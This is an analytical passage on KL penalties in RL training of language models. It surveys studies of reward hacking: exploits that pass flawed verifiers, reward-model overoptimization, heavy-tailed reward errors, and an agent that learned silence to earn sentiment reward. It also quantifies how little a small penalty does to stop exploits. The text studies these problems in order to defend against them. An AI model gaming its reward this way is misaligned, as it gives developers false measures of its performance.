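ProRL's results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, offer some evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new skills. Wu and colleagues compared the first version of ProRL with its starting model at one attempt and at the largest number they tested for each task:

| Task | One attempt: original / ProRL | Largest number of attempts | Solved at that number: original / ProRL |
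|---|---|---|---|
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2.4% / 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% / 49.2% |
| Patterns in rows of digits | 1.0% / 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% / 68.0% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% / 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% / 100% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% / 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% / 88.0% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4.0% / 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% / 30.0% |

Boxnet provides the strongest evidence that a trained model can find solutions the original lacked. ProRL solved 36.6% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts, more than the original model solved within 16,384. The graph-colouring gain is large at one attempt, but the original could solve most of those problems given enough attempts. On the last two tasks, the trained model became more reliable but solved fewer problems overall.

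Wu and colleagues suggest that training may combine skills that the original model had only in part. In the earlier ten-step example, a model that got each step right 90% of the time finished about 35% of its attempts. If the original model got each step right 40% of the time, it would finish about one attempt in 9,500 and have a 42% chance of failing all of 8,192 attempts. Practice on easier puzzles could raise the rate per step from 40% to 90%, which would make a very rare solution common.

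ProRL may also have improved by learning to put its answers in the required format. The researchers clarified the instructions and corrected many formatting differences before scoring, so formatting probably explains less of the gain than it otherwise would.

ProRL's gains show that such improvements can occur under a KL penalty with reference resets. In the ten-step example, if each step is a choice between a right and a wrong action, the divergence is about 5.5 nats. The penalty would be 0.0006 at NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001, and even at 0.04 it would be 0.22, less than the gain in reward. But ProRL's results can't show whether the penalty helped, because there was no matching run without it.

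### Penalty, sampling and reward

At the small coefficients common in reasoning models, the penalty seems to be only a small part of what limits models in solving new problems. Removing it lowered pass@256 by 1.3 points in the *SAGE* experiment and raised average accuracy by 0.4 points in Jia and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs. The effect could be larger in other settings, but both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the penalty is the main barrier.

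Sampling from the starting model limits very rare solutions much more than the KL penalty does. If the reference solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, 100 training rounds with 16 samples each have only a 1.6% chance of producing even one correct answer. The best policy at β = 0.1 would solve the problem 18% of the time, but training would probably never receive the reward needed to reach that policy. Practice on related problems could raise the odds, as the ten-step example suggests, and worked solutions from another source could remove the need to sample a correct answer first.

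Reward maximisation matters more once the model can find some correct answers. It tends to reinforce the common ones most often, and updates that improve performance on one problem can reduce it on another. Changing how training distributes the reward produced larger gains than removing the penalty, but the experiments don't measure how much of the remaining limit comes from each cause.

The penalty still keeps a rare method from overtaking a common one that earns the same reward, and a strong penalty can suppress solutions the policy has already found.

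## When the new behaviour exploits a flawed reward

A higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer, because a verifier can accept wrong answers and a learned reward model can overrate bad ones. If training makes those answers more common, the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes as the signature of reward hacking. In that case, the developer wants the KL penalty to limit the new behaviour.

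The KL penalty depends only on how likely an answer is under the policy and the reference, not on whether the answer is an exploit or a better strategy. *GARDO* (2025), a study of diffusion models, points out that the optimal policy can therefore favour a worse output whose measured reward is higher.

### The price of an exploit

Suppose the reference uses a certain exploit in 1 answer out of 1,000. A policy that always uses it has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the penalty is 6.9β. That is 0.69 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0007 at β = 0.0001. If all other answers earn the same reward, the formula for the best policy gives the exploit these shares of the answers:

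| β | Penalty for always using the exploit | Exploit's share if it earns 0.1 more | Exploit's share if it earns 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.27% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 0.28 | 1.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An extra reward of 0.1 might come from a reward model that slightly overrates a certain style, and an extra reward of 1 from a wrong answer that passes the check on a problem the model otherwise fails. At β = 0.1 the penalty suppresses the first exploit but not the second, and at the coefficients common in reasoning models it suppresses neither. The table would be the same for an equally rare but better method, so a coefficient small enough to let good methods spread does little to stop exploits.

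Sampling may not offer much protection either. A single group of 16 answers will rarely contain the exploit, but if the exploit works on many prompts, a batch of 100 prompts with 16 answers each has an 80% chance of containing it.

### Exploits that earn the same as correct answers

A verifiable reward often gives 1 to both an exploit and a correct answer. Li, Pandey and Chen point out in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) that, in that case, exploits make up the same share of accepted answers to each problem under the best policy as under the reference policy.

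Exploits can still become more common overall. Suppose the reference solves an easy problem correctly 50% of the time and uses an exploit 1% of the time. On a hard problem, it does each 1% of the time. Exploits then make up about 4% of all accepted answers. As β approaches zero, the best policy gives only accepted answers, and exploits make up 2% of them on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one. The overall share rises to 26%, although the odds of an exploit versus a correct solution haven't changed on either problem.

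Li, Pandey and Chen also studied what happens when training doesn't reach the best policy. They taught a small transformer 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared a wrong answer and trained the model on reward alone. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when all the problems shared one.

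This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. The increase to 16.0% is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. At three times the learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

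According to the formula, a KL penalty would pull the share back towards the reference's 12.8% in either case. This would help when training was spreading the exploit, but would hinder training that was removing it.

### A penalty or an early stop

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before more reward makes it worse. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies with PPO to score well on a proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following

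gold score = d · ( a − b · ln d ), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. The score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1, so a larger b brings the peak closer to the starting model.

Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the training early would. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same distance, but the gold score did not measurably improve. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

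Their finding bears on a disagreement among alignment researchers who discussed Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of the penalty. Some thought it important for the policy to stay close to existing text because people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex questions, such as whether an answer is true. If it does, the reward model has to be accurate only on familiar kinds of text.

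Others considered this a stopgap and preferred to measure what they wanted, including variety if that mattered to them, and optimise for it. They still saw a use for KL control in maintaining exploration and slowing the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up. They thought that when training changes a model only slightly, almost any limit on the changes can work, including PPO's own limit on each update.

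The disagreement depends partly on whether developers can keep correcting the reward. If they collect new judgments on the policy's latest answers, keeping policy changes slow may be enough. If the reward model stays fixed, small updates can still add up to a policy whose answers it scores inaccurately. Early stopping doesn't remove the problem, because developers have to know when to stop, and the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked. They need similar knowledge to choose β.

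The safe distance also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a scaling law that includes this amount. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be too loose for another trained on less data.

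### Rewards with extreme errors

A limit on KL can fail badly if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as true value plus error and examine how quickly the probability of large rewards falls under the reference policy as the reward grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability falls more slowly than any decaying exponential.

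For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t under the reference policy is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. A new policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by producing answers with rewards above t with probability 10/t. If t is 1,000, this happens 1% of the time and the divergence is about 0.08 nats. If t is 1 million, it happens once in 100,000 answers and the divergence is about 0.00015 nats, so the policy gets the same extra reward with almost no penalty. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, which is light-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 nats for any large t.

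Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference in the limit. But if the true value and the error in the reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

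The bad result shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The good result assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge is probably false.

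A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, rules out the extreme case but not ordinary exploits. The reward for writing GPU kernels in *Kevin* had no maximum because it included the kernel's speed, so a rare but large timing error could strongly affect the average reward.

### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

Even when the reward's errors are small, a policy can stay close to the reference and still do things that the people the reference imitates never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can be close in KL to an imitator, and the imitator close to a person, without the policy being close to the person. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them takes it 1% of the time. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats.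 A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but an infinite reverse KL from the person.

The main theorem in "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of human behaviour. For each program that fits the data, another behaves identically until some new event occurs and then acts to get the highest reward. Earlier data can't distinguish the two, so the imitator has to give the second program some probability. A policy that follows this program after the event can get nearly the highest possible reward with limited divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how simply a program can describe the reward and the event. More human data helps only by making the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

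No real language model is an imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead.

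At 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, the base model assigned high probability to further silence. At 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

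These budgets are small by the standards of reasoning models. At β = 0.001, the full 20 nats would incur a penalty of only 0.02. A low average KL per token can also be misleading. In longer conversations, the same total budget gives a lower average per token, but the 20-nat agent was silent even more often.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the human data assigns to it. When the explanations disagree too much, the agent asks a person for help. In theory, a policy that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to the trusted person. However, nobody has a practical way to build such a reference for a large model.

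### Measuring drift in what the agent reaches

Over many steps, small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. In one simulation, a controller gave diabetes patients slightly less insulin than the reference did, because the reward included the cost of insulin. Its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

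Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often two policies reach each combination of situation and action. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a correlation r under the reference, and define reward hacking as ending with less true reward than the reference earns. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference, they prove that

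true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ measured gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of frequencies. It penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. Always using the exploit that the reference uses once in 1,000 answers gives a KL of 6.9 nats but a χ² of 999. If r is 0.8, the measured gain would have to exceed 19 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any true gain. The same threshold would apply to an excellent strategy that was just as rare.

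Laidlaw and colleagues tested different penalties in five environments. These are the median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

| Environment | No penalty | Reference | KL on actions | KL on situations and actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
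| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the huge losses that occurred without one. For the glucose controller, penalising only differences from the reference policy's actions did not improve on that policy, but also penalising differences in the situations reached did. The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that writes a single reply, but they can differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation. These results use the best coefficient for each penalty, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would struggle to identify.

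The language-model result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding. Training with a penalty did far better than unrestricted training, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat unpenalised training stopped at the right time.

### Steering updates away from exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the same trade-off by varying β while training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise text. A larger β kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. SignCert-PO, a different method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached the highest peak gold score.

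It isn't always clear whether a new behaviour is an exploit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that lowering β led GRPO to produce shorter answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. The paper calls this reward hacking and attributes it partly to how GRPO averages its loss over answers. A developer who wanted only correct final answers might welcome the shorter outputs.

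Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also try to steer the policy without holding it near the reference. They argue that exploits often depend on narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. Their method penalises the squared size of the reward gradient, which favours flatter regions. In one run, a small Qwen model learned to fool the language model marking its mathematics. The gradient grew sharply as the Qwen model's true performance collapsed, and the gradient penalty prevented this collapse.

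This method did better than a KL penalty across their experiments. They also found that resetting the reference, as NVIDIA did, led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, which is another possible explanation for why resets work. But their theory assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and it doesn't cover exploits in flat regions, where the reward model is wrong about a whole range of similar answers.
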